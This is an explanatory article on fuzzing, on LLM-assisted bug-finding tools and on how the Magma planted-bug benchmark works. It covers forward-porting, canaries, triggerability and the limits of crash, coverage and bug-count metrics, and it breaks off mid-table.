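# Testing AI bug-finding tools on planted bugs: what Magma and similar benchmarks can and cannot show

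## What is a fuzzer, and why plant bugs to compare fuzzers?

Fuzzing tests software by running it on a very large number of automatically generated inputs and watching for faults. The program that does this is called a fuzzer, and the program or library under test is called the target. *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states that OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, had reported more than 50,000 bugs by 2026. In recent years, researchers have added large language models (LLMs) to fuzzers in several ways. Many measure the gain with benchmarks such as Magma, a set of real programs in which its makers planted known bugs.

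### How a fuzzer works

Most modern fuzzers follow one loop, which Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, set out in a few lines of pseudocode. The fuzzer starts from a few sample inputs, the seeds. For an image library these might be a handful of small image files. It then repeats these steps until time runs out:

1. Pick an input from a queue, which at first holds only the seeds.
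2. Mutate it, for instance by flipping some bits or overwriting a few bytes.
3. Run the target on the result.
4. If the run executed code that no earlier input had executed, add the mutated input to the queue.
5. If the target crashed, save the input so that a developer can reproduce the crash.

Most mutated inputs do nothing new, and the fuzzer discards them. Step 4 makes a fuzzer coverage-guided. Extra instructions inside the target record which branches each run takes, so the fuzzer can keep an input that gets one check further into a file parser and start later mutations from it. Coverage-guided fuzzers are also called greybox fuzzers. A blackbox fuzzer detects only whether the target crashed, while a whitebox fuzzer analyses the program's logic, which takes more time per input. The coverage-guided fuzzer AFL became the usual point of comparison. Of the 32 fuzzing papers that Klees and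 colleagues reviewed, 14 used it as their baseline, the existing tool that a new one is measured against.

A library runs only when another program calls it, so fuzzing one requires a harness, a small program that turns the fuzzer's bytes into function arguments and makes a series of calls. The harness limits which code the fuzzer can reach. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, a harness for the compression library zlib set up a data stream and called the compression function but never supplied an optional header. The code that handles the header's extra data therefore never ran, and no mutation of the input could change that, because supplying the header required another function call.

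Some faults also have no visible effect. A program that reads past the end of an array often keeps running, because it crashes only if the read lands on memory it has no access to. People who fuzz therefore usually compile the target with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program with an error report when it breaks certain rules, mostly about memory.

A trial is one run of one tool on one target for a fixed time, commonly 24 hours. Two trials with the same tool, target and seeds usually give different results, partly because the mutations are random. *SoK* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) lists other sources of randomness: the order in which the operating system schedules processes, calls that return the time or a process number, and files that several processes share. Small differences grow because an input that enters the queue early becomes the parent of many later ones.

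The differences can be big enough to reverse a comparison. Klees and colleagues ran AFL and a modified version of it, AFLFast, on nm, a small tool that lists the names in a compiled program. One AFL trial produced just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast trial around 800. But over 30 trials each, the medians were about 400 for AFL and close to 1,250 for AFLFast. Someone who ran each tool only once could have wrongly concluded that AFL performed better. Nearly three fifths of the reviewed papers appeared to rest on single runs.

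### Where a language model can enter

Conventional fuzzing requires a lot of human work. *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026), from CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, lists reading the documentation, writing the harness, configuring the tools that detect memory errors, and working out whether each crash is a new bug or a duplicate. A language model can take over parts of this preparation and can also take part in the fuzzing loop itself.

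A language model can write a fuzzer's inputs. *Fuzzing with Agents?* (2026) describes Fuzz4All, a compiler-testing tool that prompts a model to generate and mutate test programs. *SeedSmith* (2026) uses a model more sparingly, to write the seeds that an ordinary fuzzer starts from. A call to a model typically takes seconds, and in that time a fuzzer can run a small target thousands of times, so having a model write every input slows fuzzing down much more than having it write the seeds once at the start.

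Another option is to have the model write an input generator, a program that produces inputs. This helps most with binary file formats, where a random change tends to break the file so badly that the target rejects it at once. G2Fuzz has a model write generators for such files, and ELFuzz searches over many model-written generators for better ones. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Generation*, point out that one generated program can lead to a great many executions, so counting what the model wrote would miss both the reuse and the share of the work that the conventional fuzzer did. When a combined tool scores well, the conventional fuzzer therefore deserves part of the credit.

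Models also write harnesses. In early results, Google (2024) reported 26 new vulnerabilities found with AI-written harnesses in projects that OSS-Fuzz had already fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One of them, CVE-2024-9143 in the encryption library OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades, and Google judged that the existing human-written harnesses could not have exposed it. As in the zlib example, more fuzzing time does not help if the harness never makes the necessary call.

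Model-written harnesses bring two complications. The first is that chance affects the writing of the harnesses as well as the fuzzing. Lyu and colleagues had their tool FuzzAgent generate harnesses for 20 libraries five separate times, then ran five 24-hour fuzzing trials on each result. They measured the spread in branch coverage, the number of program branches that the inputs executed, as the standard deviation divided by the mean. It averaged 10.07% between rounds of harness writing and 1.28% between fuzzing trials on the same harnesses. Repeating only the fuzzing, as a careful experimenter would with a conventional tool, therefore misses most of the variation. Lyu and colleagues suspect that this has already misled people about an earlier tool, PromeFuzz, which reportedly covered 1.22 times as many branches as PromptFuzz in a comparison based on a single round of harness writing. Over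 five rounds, the ratio was 0.95, though differences in set-up may account for some of the gap.

The other complication is false crashes. If a harness calls a library in a way that the library's documentation forbids, the resulting crash is due to an error in the harness, even when it happens deep inside the library. In the same experiments, PromeFuzz labelled 316 distinct crashes as library bugs, and a manual check confirmed one. FuzzAgent, which inspects the state of the running program before it classifies a crash, labelled 128, of which 102 were confirmed. One tool's own developers made these measurements against their competitors, but the results show that a crash is good evidence of a library bug only when the harness is sound.

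One system can combine several of these roles. In CERT Polska's fuzzlab, a model writes harnesses, sorts crashes, and supplies structured input values late in a run, when random mutation has stopped producing results. All such tools are LLM-assisted fuzzers. However much the model contributes, they still run the target on many inputs and flag a possible bug only when the target crashes or a sanitizer reports an error.

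A code-reading agent works differently. It looks for bugs by reading the source code, much as a human auditor would, and may then write a test to confirm a suspicion. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives a plain account of one. The system assigns the model a particular file, tells it that there is a bug in this part of the code, and asks it to find the bug and build a test case that demonstrates it. The test matters. Mozilla's earlier experiments, in which models such as GPT-4 only read the code, produced too many false reports to be practical at scale. (Mozilla's engineers call the software around the model a harness as well, but it is not the driver program that a fuzzer needs.)

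Such an agent may run the target a few times, or not at all. It does not need feedback from repeated executions to guide its search, so it can look for bugs that fuzzers handle badly. Park and Yun (2026), in *Agentic Fuzzing*, name logic bugs in mature code as one such class, because triggering one often takes several steps of reasoning that produce no distinctive feedback during execution. One of the bugs Mozilla published, number 2026305, is an overflow in table layout code that fuzzers had missed for years. A tool with "fuzzing" in its name may not run the target on many inputs. This matters because a benchmark that detects a planted bug only when the faulty code executes will not count a correct written diagnosis.

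### Why plant bugs

Suppose one fuzzer finds twelve bugs in a video library and another finds eight. The first did better, at least this time, but nobody knows whether it found twelve out of thirteen bugs or twelve out of four hundred, because there is no complete list of the bugs in ordinary software.

In *LAVA* (2016), Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues called this an obstacle to science. Researchers typically judged a bug-finding tool by running it and seeing what it found, so they had no measure of how often it missed a bug or raised a false alarm. People can work out the false-alarm rate by checking every report by hand, as Lyu and colleagues did, though this takes effort. But checking reports cannot give the miss rate, which is the number of bugs missed divided by the number present. Long testing does not show that a program is nearly free of bugs either, since Google found 26 in projects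 that had already been heavily fuzzed.

Comparing fuzzers on software in use poses a further difficulty, which *Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer, 2020) calls version divergence. Maintainers fix the bugs that one fuzzer finds, so a second fuzzer run later on the newer version has fewer bugs left to find and looks weaker.

The total number of bugs in the program is therefore unknown, and the number a fuzzer has found is also hard to count, because many crashes can share one cause. If a program fails to check the length of a field, any input with an overlong field may crash it, and a fuzzer can produce thousands of such inputs. AFL tries to remove duplicates by counting a crash as new when the input took a different path through the code. Klees and colleagues tested this method on cxxfilt, a small tool that decodes names in compiled C++ programs, using 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL had counted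 as unique. They built 812 successive versions of the program, one for each relevant change to its source, and ran every input on every version to see which change stopped each crash. Nine bug fixes stopped the crashes for all but about a hundred of the inputs.

Another method groups crashes by the last few function calls before the failure. It did better, producing 595 groups for the nine bugs. But about 16% of the groups mixed crashes from different bugs, so a tool relying on this method could discard a distinct bug as a duplicate.

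Errors of this size matter more when they affect some tools more than others, as they did in this experiment. AFLFast produced far more "unique" crashes than AFL, a difference that chance could hardly explain (p = 10⁻¹⁰). But it found only slightly more actual bugs per trial, and that difference missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.066).

Planting bugs deals with both problems. Whoever plants them knows how many there are and can attach a check to each one that records when an input triggers it. This knowledge is called the ground truth, and it doesn't depend on the tool being tested. Dolan-Gavitt made the strong claim, printed in CIO, that the only way to evaluate a bug finder is to control the number of bugs. His team's system, LAVA, automatically inserted thousands of artificial bugs into eight real programs and supplied an input that triggers each one.

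Artificial bugs are easy to make, but they may be unsuitable for comparing fuzzers. Schloegel and colleagues report that researchers now regard LAVA-M, the benchmark built from such bugs, as flawed because its bugs are easy for fuzzers to find and do not correspond to real ones. Magma instead uses real bugs that developers had already fixed, put back into real programs. In *The Impact of Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026) count at least 45 research papers that used it for evaluation between 2021 and 2025.

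Even so, the denominator includes only the planted bugs. The same programs probably contain others that nobody has found, and finding one of those doesn't raise a tool's score. Magma's bugs are also all ones that somebody once found, which makes them an unrepresentative sample of the bugs that remain in software today.

Tools that use a language model now do well on such suites. *SDLLMFuzz* (2026), for example, reports that its LLM-assisted fuzzer found more of Magma's bugs than traditional greybox fuzzers did, and found them sooner. Even if the figures are right, such a result has several possible explanations. Perhaps the model supplied inputs that random mutation would have taken weeks to reach, and would do the same for a program that nobody has tested before. But the tool may have had better seeds or more computing power than its rival. The model may have seen the public bug reports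 from which Magma's makers took their bugs, or Magma's few programs may happen to suit the tool. Someone choosing a tool to run on their own code would need to know which explanation is right, and the score alone can't settle that.

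## How does Magma plant its bugs, and how many of them can be found?

Hazimeh and colleagues plant a bug in Magma by undoing its fix in a recent version of a program, in which the developers have fixed every bug they know about. They call this forward-porting because it moves an old bug into newer code. They also add a few lines of code that record when an input triggers the bug.

Undoing a repair may not bring the bug back if the surrounding code has changed too much since, and the added lines may describe the fault inexactly. Counting the bugs in Magma is therefore easy, but working out how many of them a tool could possibly find is much harder. A percentage score depends heavily on which of these two numbers is the denominator.

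### Undoing a fix

For each bug, somebody has to do the following by hand:

1. Find a public bug report, and check that the bug affects the program's core code.
2. Find the change with which the developers fixed it. One change sometimes repairs several bugs, and then the person has to separate out the relevant part so as not to bring back other bugs by accident. A fix can also be spread over several changes, for instance because the first attempt missed some cases.
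3. Undo the fix in the current version of the program.
4. Work out what has to be true for the fault to occur, and write it as a true-or-false expression. For a missing length check, this might be "the field is longer than the buffer". Sometimes the values in the expression aren't available at that point in the program, and the person has to add variables that carry them there.
5. Insert a canary just before the code that can fail. The canary is a function call that evaluates the expression and records the result.

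Step 4 involves reading bug reports as well as code, because the developers' discussion often explains what they meant a check to do. This was one reason Magma's makers decided against automating the work. Another was that the fixes for 34% of the original 118 bugs changed more than one block, function or module. HexHive, the research group at the Swiss university EPFL that maintains Magma, estimates that automation would take five to ten person-years. Two third-year undergraduates with no background in security added more than 60 bugs by hand in one semester, spending under 1.8 hours per bug.

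Those 1.8 hours cover finding the location, working out the condition and writing the canary, but not showing that some input can trigger the bug. HexHive plants bugs without first showing this and hopes to get the evidence later, mostly from the fuzzers that people run on the benchmark.

Forward-porting gives Magma more known bugs per program than it would get by adding canaries to an old version with its bugs still in it, because any one version contains few known bugs. Google's Fuzzer Test Suite, which uses old versions, averages about two per program, while Magma averaged almost 17 at its release. An old version also contains bugs that developers found and fixed later, and a fuzzer can crash on one of these without leaving a usable record if nobody has written a canary for it. In a recent version, developers have already fixed the known bugs, so the only ones present are those Magma puts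 back with canaries. Fuzzers still crash on unknown bugs, and Magma's makers plan to study the cause of each crash and add the bug to the benchmark.

HexHive had no fixed rules for choosing bugs, though it favoured recent reports and those marked critical. Magma supports only single-threaded targets written in C or C++, so its bugs do not include faults caused by threads interfering with each other.

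### What a canary records

Hazimeh and colleagues illustrate the canary with a toy example. A function holds three numbers, a, b and c, and divides c by the product of a and b. If the product is zero, the division fails. The canary goes on the line above:

```
magma_log(42, (a == 0) | (b == 0));
x = c / (a * b);
```

The number 42 identifies the bug. Whenever the program executes the first line, the canary adds one to the count of times bug 42 was reached. If the expression is true, it also adds one to the count of times the bug was triggered. An input that leads to a = 3 and b = 5 raises only the first count, while an input that leads to a = 0 raises both, and the program then divides by zero. A separate monitor reads the counts every few seconds, so they do not depend on what the fuzzer detects or saves.

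The record is only as accurate as the expression, and even the toy example's expression misses a case. The example uses 32-bit unsigned numbers, which wrap around when a result is too large, so 65,536 times 65,536 comes out as zero. With those values the division fails although neither number is zero, so the canary records the bug as reached but not triggered.

Conditions for real bugs can also be too broad. HexHive takes each condition from the developers' fix, which often rules out more cases than those that would crash the program. Later changes to the program may prevent a crash the bug once caused. In either case, the canary can report a triggered bug while the program keeps running normally.

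Magma measures whether a fuzzer reaches, triggers and detects each bug. A fuzzer reaches a bug when one of its inputs makes the program execute the canary. It triggers the bug when the canary's condition is also true. It detects the bug when it registers a fault, usually because the program crashes or a sanitizer stops it. The canary can record only the first two, so Hazimeh and colleagues measured detection afterwards by rerunning the saved inputs on a copy of the program compiled with a sanitizer.

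A fuzzer can trigger a bug without detecting it. One example is CVE-2015-8472 (the number refers to an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities), a bug in the image library libpng. Because of this bug, two ways of looking up the size of a picture's colour table can give different answers. In the original experiments, all seven fuzzers triggered it, after 24 seconds on average. But the bug doesn't make the program crash or break any rule about memory, so a developer who fuzzed libpng in the ordinary way would not learn that it exists. No sanitizer can report it unless somebody first specifies the right answer.

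### When recording stops

Once one bug has been triggered, the program may have overwritten its own data, so we can learn little about the input from what happens afterwards. In a second toy example from the Magma paper, a function copies a piece of text into a 16-byte buffer. The length of the text is stored directly after the buffer, and the function later divides by that length. An empty text therefore causes a division by zero. A text of exactly 16 characters does too, but only because it overflows the buffer, and the zero byte that marks its end changes the stored length to zero.

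Once a run triggers a bug, all of Magma's canaries stop recording, both for bugs reached and for bugs triggered. This keeps corrupted runs from inflating the score. But if an easy bug comes before a harder one on the same path, an input that would trigger both gets credit only for the easy one. To get credit for the harder bug, the fuzzer has to find an input that gets past the easy one without triggering it.

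Magma can also crash the program as soon as a canary's condition is true. Hazimeh and colleagues call canaries used this way "fatal" and compare them to an ideal sanitizer that never misses a fault. The crash makes the fuzzer save the input. The fuzzer can also run more inputs in the same time, because it doesn't need a real sanitizer, which would slow the program down. But in this mode every triggered bug looks like a detected one, including the colour-table inconsistency that no real sanitizer would report. Magma's original experiments used fatal canaries, so their totals count the bugs the fuzzers triggered, and someone using the same fuzzers without canaries would have noticed fewer.

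### Keeping the canary out of the feedback

A canary could spoil the measurement by helping the fuzzer. If it were an ordinary "if" statement that recorded a trigger when its condition was true, it would add a branch to the compiled program, and a coverage-guided fuzzer keeps inputs that execute new branches. Conditions with two parts would help the fuzzer most. A program normally checks the second part only if the first hasn't already settled the result, which creates another branch between them. The fuzzer would then keep an input that satisfied half of the condition and mutate it until it satisfied the other half, guided by a branch that the real program doesn't contain.

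Magma's canary therefore contains no branch. It evaluates the whole expression every time, gets 1 for true or 0 for false, and adds that number to the count. The program executes the same instructions whether or not the bug was triggered, so branch coverage stays the same. Magma also stops counting after the first trigger without using a branch. Once a bug has been triggered, the canary still does the arithmetic but adds zero.

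Hazimeh and colleagues wrote the operators that join two-part conditions in assembly code for x86-64 processors, the kind in most servers, to keep compilers from putting branches back in. On other processors Magma uses ordinary C operators, which are less reliable because a compiler may rearrange them. The researchers also considered running every input on two copies of the program, one with canaries and one without, and showing the fuzzer coverage only from the copy without them. They rejected this as too complicated and too slow.

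Some fuzzers track how data moves through memory, and these could still detect a branch-free canary's writes. The paper suggests repeating the trials without canaries and comparing the results. A language model that reads the source code can also see the canary, because the call and its condition are visible there.

### How many bugs can a fuzzer trigger?

Magma has had three main versions. The table gives the size of each and, for two of them, the totals that Magma's own team published from 24-hour runs.

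| Version | Year | Programs | Planted bugs | Reached | Triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2020 | 7 | 118 | 74 | 43 |
| 1.2 | 2021 | 9 | 138 | – | – |
| 1.3 | 2025 | 9 | 127 | 77 | 43 |

The seven original programs handle PNG images, TIFF images, XML, PDF files, encryption, databases and the PHP language. Version 1.2 added the audio library libsndfile and the programming language Lua.

For version 1.0, Hazimeh and colleagues ran seven fuzzers, with ten 24-hour trials for each fuzzer on each target. Together the fuzzers triggered 43 bugs, reached another 31 without triggering them, and never reached the remaining 44. By the paper's timings, the fuzzers took 35 seconds or less on average to reach 16 of the 31. They then kept executing the faulty code for the rest of the day without meeting the conditions that trigger the bugs.

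This might happen for two reasons, which the counts can't distinguish. The condition may be possible but rare, in which case a better fuzzer would meet it. Or there may be no input that can meet it in the version where the bug now sits, in which case the fuzzer has missed nothing.

One way to tell is to produce an input that triggers the bug. Magma calls this a proof of vulnerability, and at the time of the paper 54 of the 118 bugs had one. The score changes a great deal with the choice of denominator:

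- Out of all 118 planted bugs, the 43 that the fuzzers triggered are 36%.
- Out of the 54 verified bugs, they are 80%.

The best single fuzzer triggered 37 bugs, which is 31% or 69% depending on which total is used. On this evidence, seven well-known fuzzers together miss about two thirds of the bugs by the larger total, or about one fifth by the smaller.

Hazimeh and colleagues write that only bugs with a proof can be used to measure performance with confidence. That is sensible, since a fuzzer shouldn't be blamed for missing a bug that is impossible to trigger. But the 80% is hard to interpret because of where the proofs came from. The paper's list of bugs marks just five proofs as taken from public bug reports. That leaves 49, which is also the number of bugs that the same seven fuzzers triggered in seven-day runs. The 80% therefore comes close to comparing the number of bugs the fuzzers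 triggered in a day with the number they triggered in a week.

None of the seven fuzzers triggered any of the five bugs whose proofs came from reports, even in a week. This could be an artefact, because if Magma's developers looked for a published proof only where fuzzing had failed, the count had to be zero. Still, each of the five bugs has a known triggering input, so the fuzzers missed bugs that can be triggered.

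At least some of the unverified bugs can be triggered, but only with difficulty. The seven-day runs triggered seven bugs that no fuzzer had triggered in 24 hours. Every fuzzer reached one of these, AAH029 in the XML library, within about 15 seconds, but only one fuzzer triggered it, after more than six and a half days. If the runs had ended after six days, they would have provided no evidence that the bug could be triggered.

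The total number of bugs in Magma matters when someone reports the share of bugs a fuzzer found or missed, or compares counts from papers that used different versions. It does not affect which of two fuzzers triggered more bugs on the same version, because a bug that cannot be triggered adds nothing to either count.

### What happens when the programs change

Other researchers have tested how well forward-porting works, using bugs that were known to be triggerable in the original program. In *Evaluating the maintainability of forward-porting vulnerabilities in fuzzer benchmarks*, Riom, Houy and colleagues (2025) collected 32 of Magma's bugs for which they found a public triggering input. They checked that each input triggered the bug in the original faulty version but not in the fixed one. Then they restored the faulty lines in later versions of the program and ran the same input again.

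In the current versions, mostly from 2024, this simple approach worked for 17 of the 32. The researchers also tried to reverse the fixes automatically with git, the standard tool for tracking changes to source code. That did not work directly for any of the programs, because the code around every fix had changed too much.

Riom and colleagues also tested older reference versions, which bear more directly on Magma's original 118 bugs. For the PNG, TIFF and XML libraries, these were the versions in which Magma 1.0 had planted its bugs. Across all the programs, undoing the fix was enough for the known input to trigger 24 of the 32 bugs. It was not enough for the other eight, even in versions close to the ones Magma began with. If the rest of the suite is similar, a fair number of its 118 bugs may have been impossible to trigger from the start. But bugs with a public triggering input aren't a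 random sample, so we can't assume that a quarter of the whole suite has this problem.

The researchers then looked for the later changes that interfered. Some were trivial. For CVE-2016-3658, a bug in the TIFF library, the maintainers had added two characters to a variable's name. In other cases, they had removed the small tool that the triggering input was made for. Most often, in 18 of 33 changes, developers had improved how the program checks or processes its input. This gave the program a second layer of protection, so it stayed safe even without the original fix.

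Riom and colleagues revived nine more bugs by also reversing one to three of these later changes per bug, for a total of 26 of 32, or 81%. (Their paper gives the percentage as 76%.) They gave up on the other six, which required reversing too many changes or changes spread over too many files. In one case, CVE-2019-9959 in the PDF library Poppler, a single obstructing change touched fourteen files.

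The work took over a year, and in the hardest cases it took up to a week to find one obstructing change. This is far more than the 1.8 hours per bug that HexHive reports, but HexHive's figure is for students inserting a bug, while Riom and colleagues had to show that the bug still worked.

Every change reversed to revive a bug makes the code less recent, and testing fuzzers on recent code is the appeal of forward-porting. Reversing changes also has side effects. Two of the revived Lua bugs could not be put into the same version because each needed a different form of the same code. One of them made most of Lua's own test suite fail, so a fuzzer working on that version would be testing a partly broken program. For libpng, 7 of 32 tests failed with both bugs in place, though those failures had to do with the missing fix itself.

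The study's main weakness is that it used one triggering input per bug. Riom and colleagues acknowledge that if that input stops working, a different one might still trigger the bug. Magma's results show that this matters. Two of the six bugs they gave up on are CVE-2016-10270 in the TIFF library and CVE-2016-1762 in the XML library. They could not trigger either one, even in the versions that Magma 1.0 used. In Magma's own experiments on those same versions, all seven fuzzers triggered both bugs, one in about 20 minutes on average and the other in 22 seconds.

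The fuzzers may have found inputs that differ from the published ones. The canary's condition may also be true in cases where the original fault no longer follows, as HexHive warns can happen. If so, a fuzzer can score two of the easiest points on the benchmark without causing any real fault. Riom and colleagues could not check this with the public data, because Magma's published files included 19,739 crashing inputs but nothing that matched them to particular bugs.

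*Investigating the Effectiveness of Forward-Porting Bugs*, a thesis, reports much less success. Of 22 bugs ported to the latest versions of three libraries, one could be triggered and two could be reached. The thesis concludes that many planted bugs become obsolete or come to depend on conditions that no input can satisfy. Part of the difference from 17 out of 32 may come from the choice of bugs, since Riom and colleagues kept only those with a working public input. In both studies, undoing the fix was often not enough to bring a bug back.

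### The 2025 update

Magma's team had the same trouble. In their 2026 retrospective, Hazimeh and colleagues report that 57 of the 138 patches in Magma 1.2 could no longer be applied because the programs had changed. For version 1.3, they updated the programs to recent releases, repaired most of the broken patches and retired 11 bugs.

They also searched the public catalogue and found 246 vulnerabilities reported in Magma's programs since version 1.2. It seems that none of these were added to version 1.3, because it has exactly 127 bugs, which is 138 minus 11. Version 1.3 has current code but still uses bugs from 2021 or earlier.

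To test the new version, the team ran three fuzzers for 24 hours. Together, the fuzzers reached 77 of the 127 bugs (61%) and triggered 43 (34%). AFL++, a successor to AFL, triggered 40, honggfuzz 28 and libFuzzer 10. In 2020, honggfuzz had done better than AFL++. The fuzzers tested on version 1.0 also triggered 43 bugs, and the percentages reached and triggered were similar, but the two experiments used different fuzzers and different sets of bugs, so the match is probably a coincidence.

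The team concludes that the updated bugs are still meaningful and reachable. This is fair for the 43 triggered bugs, allowing for doubts about individual canaries, but the question from 2020 is still open for the other 84. The retrospective gives no new count of bugs with a proof, so readers can't calculate a percentage for version 1.3 to compare with the 80% for version 1.0. It reports that 91% of the 57 bugs "ported from older versions" were reached and 34% triggered, but doesn't explain how all 57 can have been ported if 11 of the patches were retired.

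Version 1.3 has a better way to settle such questions, a mode for building a central collection of triggering inputs and crash logs that would let outsiders check each bug themselves. Filling the collection is slow. Vaccino's poster *Maintaining Magma*, about a summer project at HexHive, lists seven finished proofs and five in progress.

To interpret the number of Magma bugs a tool found, readers need to know which version of Magma it ran on. Tools aren't always tested on the newest version, and HexHive tells users to download version 1.2.1 in its *Getting started* instructions. A count of 40 from that version and a count of 40 from version 1.3 refer to different sets of bugs in different code.

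### The tilt towards bugs that fuzzers can find

Magma mostly verifies a planted bug by fuzzing it, and the bug joins the verified list if a fuzzer triggers it. A real bug that fuzzers handle badly is therefore less likely to be verified. This is partly why fuzzers do well on the verified list.

The bias begins even earlier, with the bug reports. Magma runs its targets through harnesses called drivers, many of which OSS-Fuzz also uses. On the project's home page, Hazimeh and colleagues note that most of the reports behind Magma's bugs mention these drivers in their instructions for reproducing the bug. So for most of the planted bugs, somebody had already shown that an input to one of the drivers could trigger the original bug. A bug that needed a different sequence of calls to the library was less likely to be included.

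The 2020 paper also raises the point about verification but calls it a "nonissue", arguing that anyone can get an unverified bug added to the verified list by producing an input that triggers it, by any means, and that this should even out the distribution over time.

This would work if people with many different kinds of tools sent in proofs. But almost all the papers the retrospective lists as using Magma are about fuzzing, so new proofs will mostly come from fuzzers. The reply also deals only with bugs that are already planted, so it doesn't help with kinds of bugs that rarely appeared in the original reports.

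Cleaning up the benchmark can also strengthen this bias. According to Laidlaw Scholars Network's *Maintaining Magma*, Vaccino's project removed bugs for which no proof could be found. This makes the denominator more accurate because it includes fewer impossible bugs, but it also removes any real bugs that nobody has triggered yet. Unless someone can prove that a bug's condition is impossible to meet, the maintainers risk removing a real bug.

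Neither denominator works well for judging a new kind of tool, such as a language model that might help a fuzzer trigger bugs that random mutation almost never triggers. Version 1.0's verified list leaves few bugs for such a tool to add, since the seven conventional fuzzers together had already triggered 43 of the 54 in a day. The full list of 118 leaves many more, but nobody knows how many of the unverified ones can be triggered. If the new tool does trigger one, its input proves that the bug can be triggered, provided that the program also misbehaves when someone runs that input without the canary. Readers can check this if a paper lists which bugs a tool triggered and publishes the inputs, but not if it reports only a total.

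## What do branch coverage, bug counts and time to bug measure?

Researchers usually summarise a fuzzer's results by the number of crashes it produced, branches it executed or distinct bugs it found, or by how quickly it found those bugs. A tool can rank first on one of these measures and lower on another in the same experiment.

### Crashes

A fuzzer saves the inputs that crash the target, so crashes are easy to count. But crash counts can be misleading for comparing how many bugs tools find, because some bugs produce far more "unique" crashes than others. If every bug produced about 6,000 crashes, the tool with more crashes would still have found more bugs.

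In the cxxfilt experiment by Klees and colleagues, nine bug fixes accounted for nearly all of 57,142 supposedly unique crashes. One bug caused 31,103 of the crashing inputs, and another caused two. The three most prolific bugs together caused 98%, and every trial of both AFL and AFLFast found all three. The crash count therefore measured almost entirely how often each fuzzer hit those three bugs, which is how AFLFast could produce far more crashes than AFL but find hardly any more bugs.

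The inflation comes from AFL's counting rule. AFL counts a crash as new if the run took a branch that no earlier crash had taken, or skipped one that all earlier crashes had taken. Suppose a program checks whether its input begins with the letter "a" and then crashes either way. AFL reports two unique crashes for one bug.

Grouping crashes by the last few function calls reduced the overcount from 6,339 per bug to 66, but the errors were still uneven. The bug with the most crashing inputs was split into 362 groups, while a bug with 568 crashing inputs was placed in only one. Both groups for the bug with two inputs also contained crashes from other bugs, so a researcher who kept one input per group could have missed that bug entirely.

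cxxfilt is a single small program, and Klees and colleagues leave open whether others behave the same way. Schloegel and colleagues found a similar problem when they re-examined MemLock, a fuzzer that uses a program's memory consumption as extra feedback. On three targets, MemLock produced significantly more unique crashes than AFL. When the researchers traced the crashes to their causes, AFL had found four bugs and MemLock three. Part of MemLock's feedback is how deeply function calls are nested, which may lead it to save many crashes with the same cause.

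### Branch coverage

Branch coverage is useful because researchers can measure it on a program with no known bugs. It is also relevant to finding bugs, since a fuzzer cannot trigger a bug in code it never executes.

But executing the faulty code is often not enough to trigger the bug. In the toy example that divides by the product of a and b, a fuzzer gets full credit for covering the line with a harmless input such as a = 3 and b = 5. If it later tries an input where a = 0, it finds the bug, but its coverage may not change.

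Magma records reaching a bug separately from triggering it, so we can see how often this matters. The table gives average times for four bugs in the original 24-hour experiments by Hazimeh and colleagues. The averages cover all seven fuzzers and count a miss as 24 hours.

| Bug | Program | Type | Time to reach | Time to trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAH037 | XML library | Read past the end of a buffer | 8 seconds | 21 seconds |
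| MAE115 | OpenSSL | Out-of-bounds read | 12 seconds | 20.6 hours |
| AAH014 | TIFF library | Out-of-bounds read | 15.6 hours | 15.6 hours |
| AAH018 | TIFF library | Access before the start of a buffer | 1.9 hours | Never triggered |

Every fuzzer reached MAE115's faulty code in 10 to 15 seconds, but then usually executed it for most of the day without triggering the bug. Hazimeh and colleagues suggest that such bugs depend on complicated conditions in the program's data. Fuzzers that reached AAH014 triggered it almost immediately, so the only difficulty was reaching the code. Coverage is a good guide to whether a fuzzer will trigger bugs like AAH014, but Magma contains many bugs like MAE115, for which it is a poor guide.

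FairFuzz, a modified AFL designed to increase coverage, may be an example of a fuzzer that does well on branch coverage but poorly on bug counts. Its developers evaluated it by branch coverage alone and reported the highest coverage of any fuzzer they tested on xmllint, a tool that comes with the XML library. On Magma, FairFuzz did significantly worse at triggering bugs in that library, and also in OpenSSL and PHP. Hazimeh and colleagues did not measure coverage, though, so FairFuzz may also have covered less code in their trials.

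Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) made the largest direct comparison of the two measures in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*. They ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs, with 20 trials of 23 hours for each combination. They chose program versions in which OSS-Fuzz had found unusually many bugs, rather than planting bugs themselves. Their trials produced 341,595 bug reports, which they reduced to 235 distinct bugs, with two engineers doing the last step by hand. In seven of the 24 programs, none of the fuzzers found any bugs, even though the programs had been chosen this way.

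Coverage and bugs found were very strongly correlated, at 0.91 on average, where 1 means that two quantities always rise together. The correlation is high partly because Böhme and colleagues calculated it over the course of a trial, and both numbers are running totals that can't go down. The result shows that a fuzzer finds more bugs as it covers more code, but not that a fuzzer with more coverage than its rival also finds more bugs.

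To test that, the researchers ranked the ten fuzzers on each program twice, once by coverage and once by bugs. The two rankings correlated at only about 0.5. They also compared the fuzzers in pairs. Where a pair differed significantly on both measures, the share of programs on which the fuzzer with better coverage did worse on bugs was usually 10% to 20%. With a much stricter significance threshold for both measures, disagreement between branch coverage and bug count fell to about 4%.

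That last figure is of little use to someone who has measured only coverage, because they cannot know whether the difference in bugs would also be significant. When Böhme and colleagues required a significant difference in coverage alone, the two measures disagreed about the better fuzzer on 18% to 23% of programs. Coverage therefore identifies the fuzzer that finds more bugs much more often than chance would, but a paper that reports only higher coverage has not shown that its tool finds more bugs.

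The disagreement could arise because bugs are rare, which might make bug counts the noisier measure. Madadi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *In Bugs We Trust?*, tested this with a method that psychologists use to check questionnaires. They split a benchmark's harnesses at random into two halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. They then averaged the agreement over up to 10,000 splits. For Magma, they ran eight fuzzers on 18 harnesses from version 1.2. They also reused Böhme and colleagues' data on nine fuzzers and 16 harnesses from FuzzBench, Google's platform for comparing fuzzers.

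| Ranking on one half | Ranking on the other half | Magma | FuzzBench |
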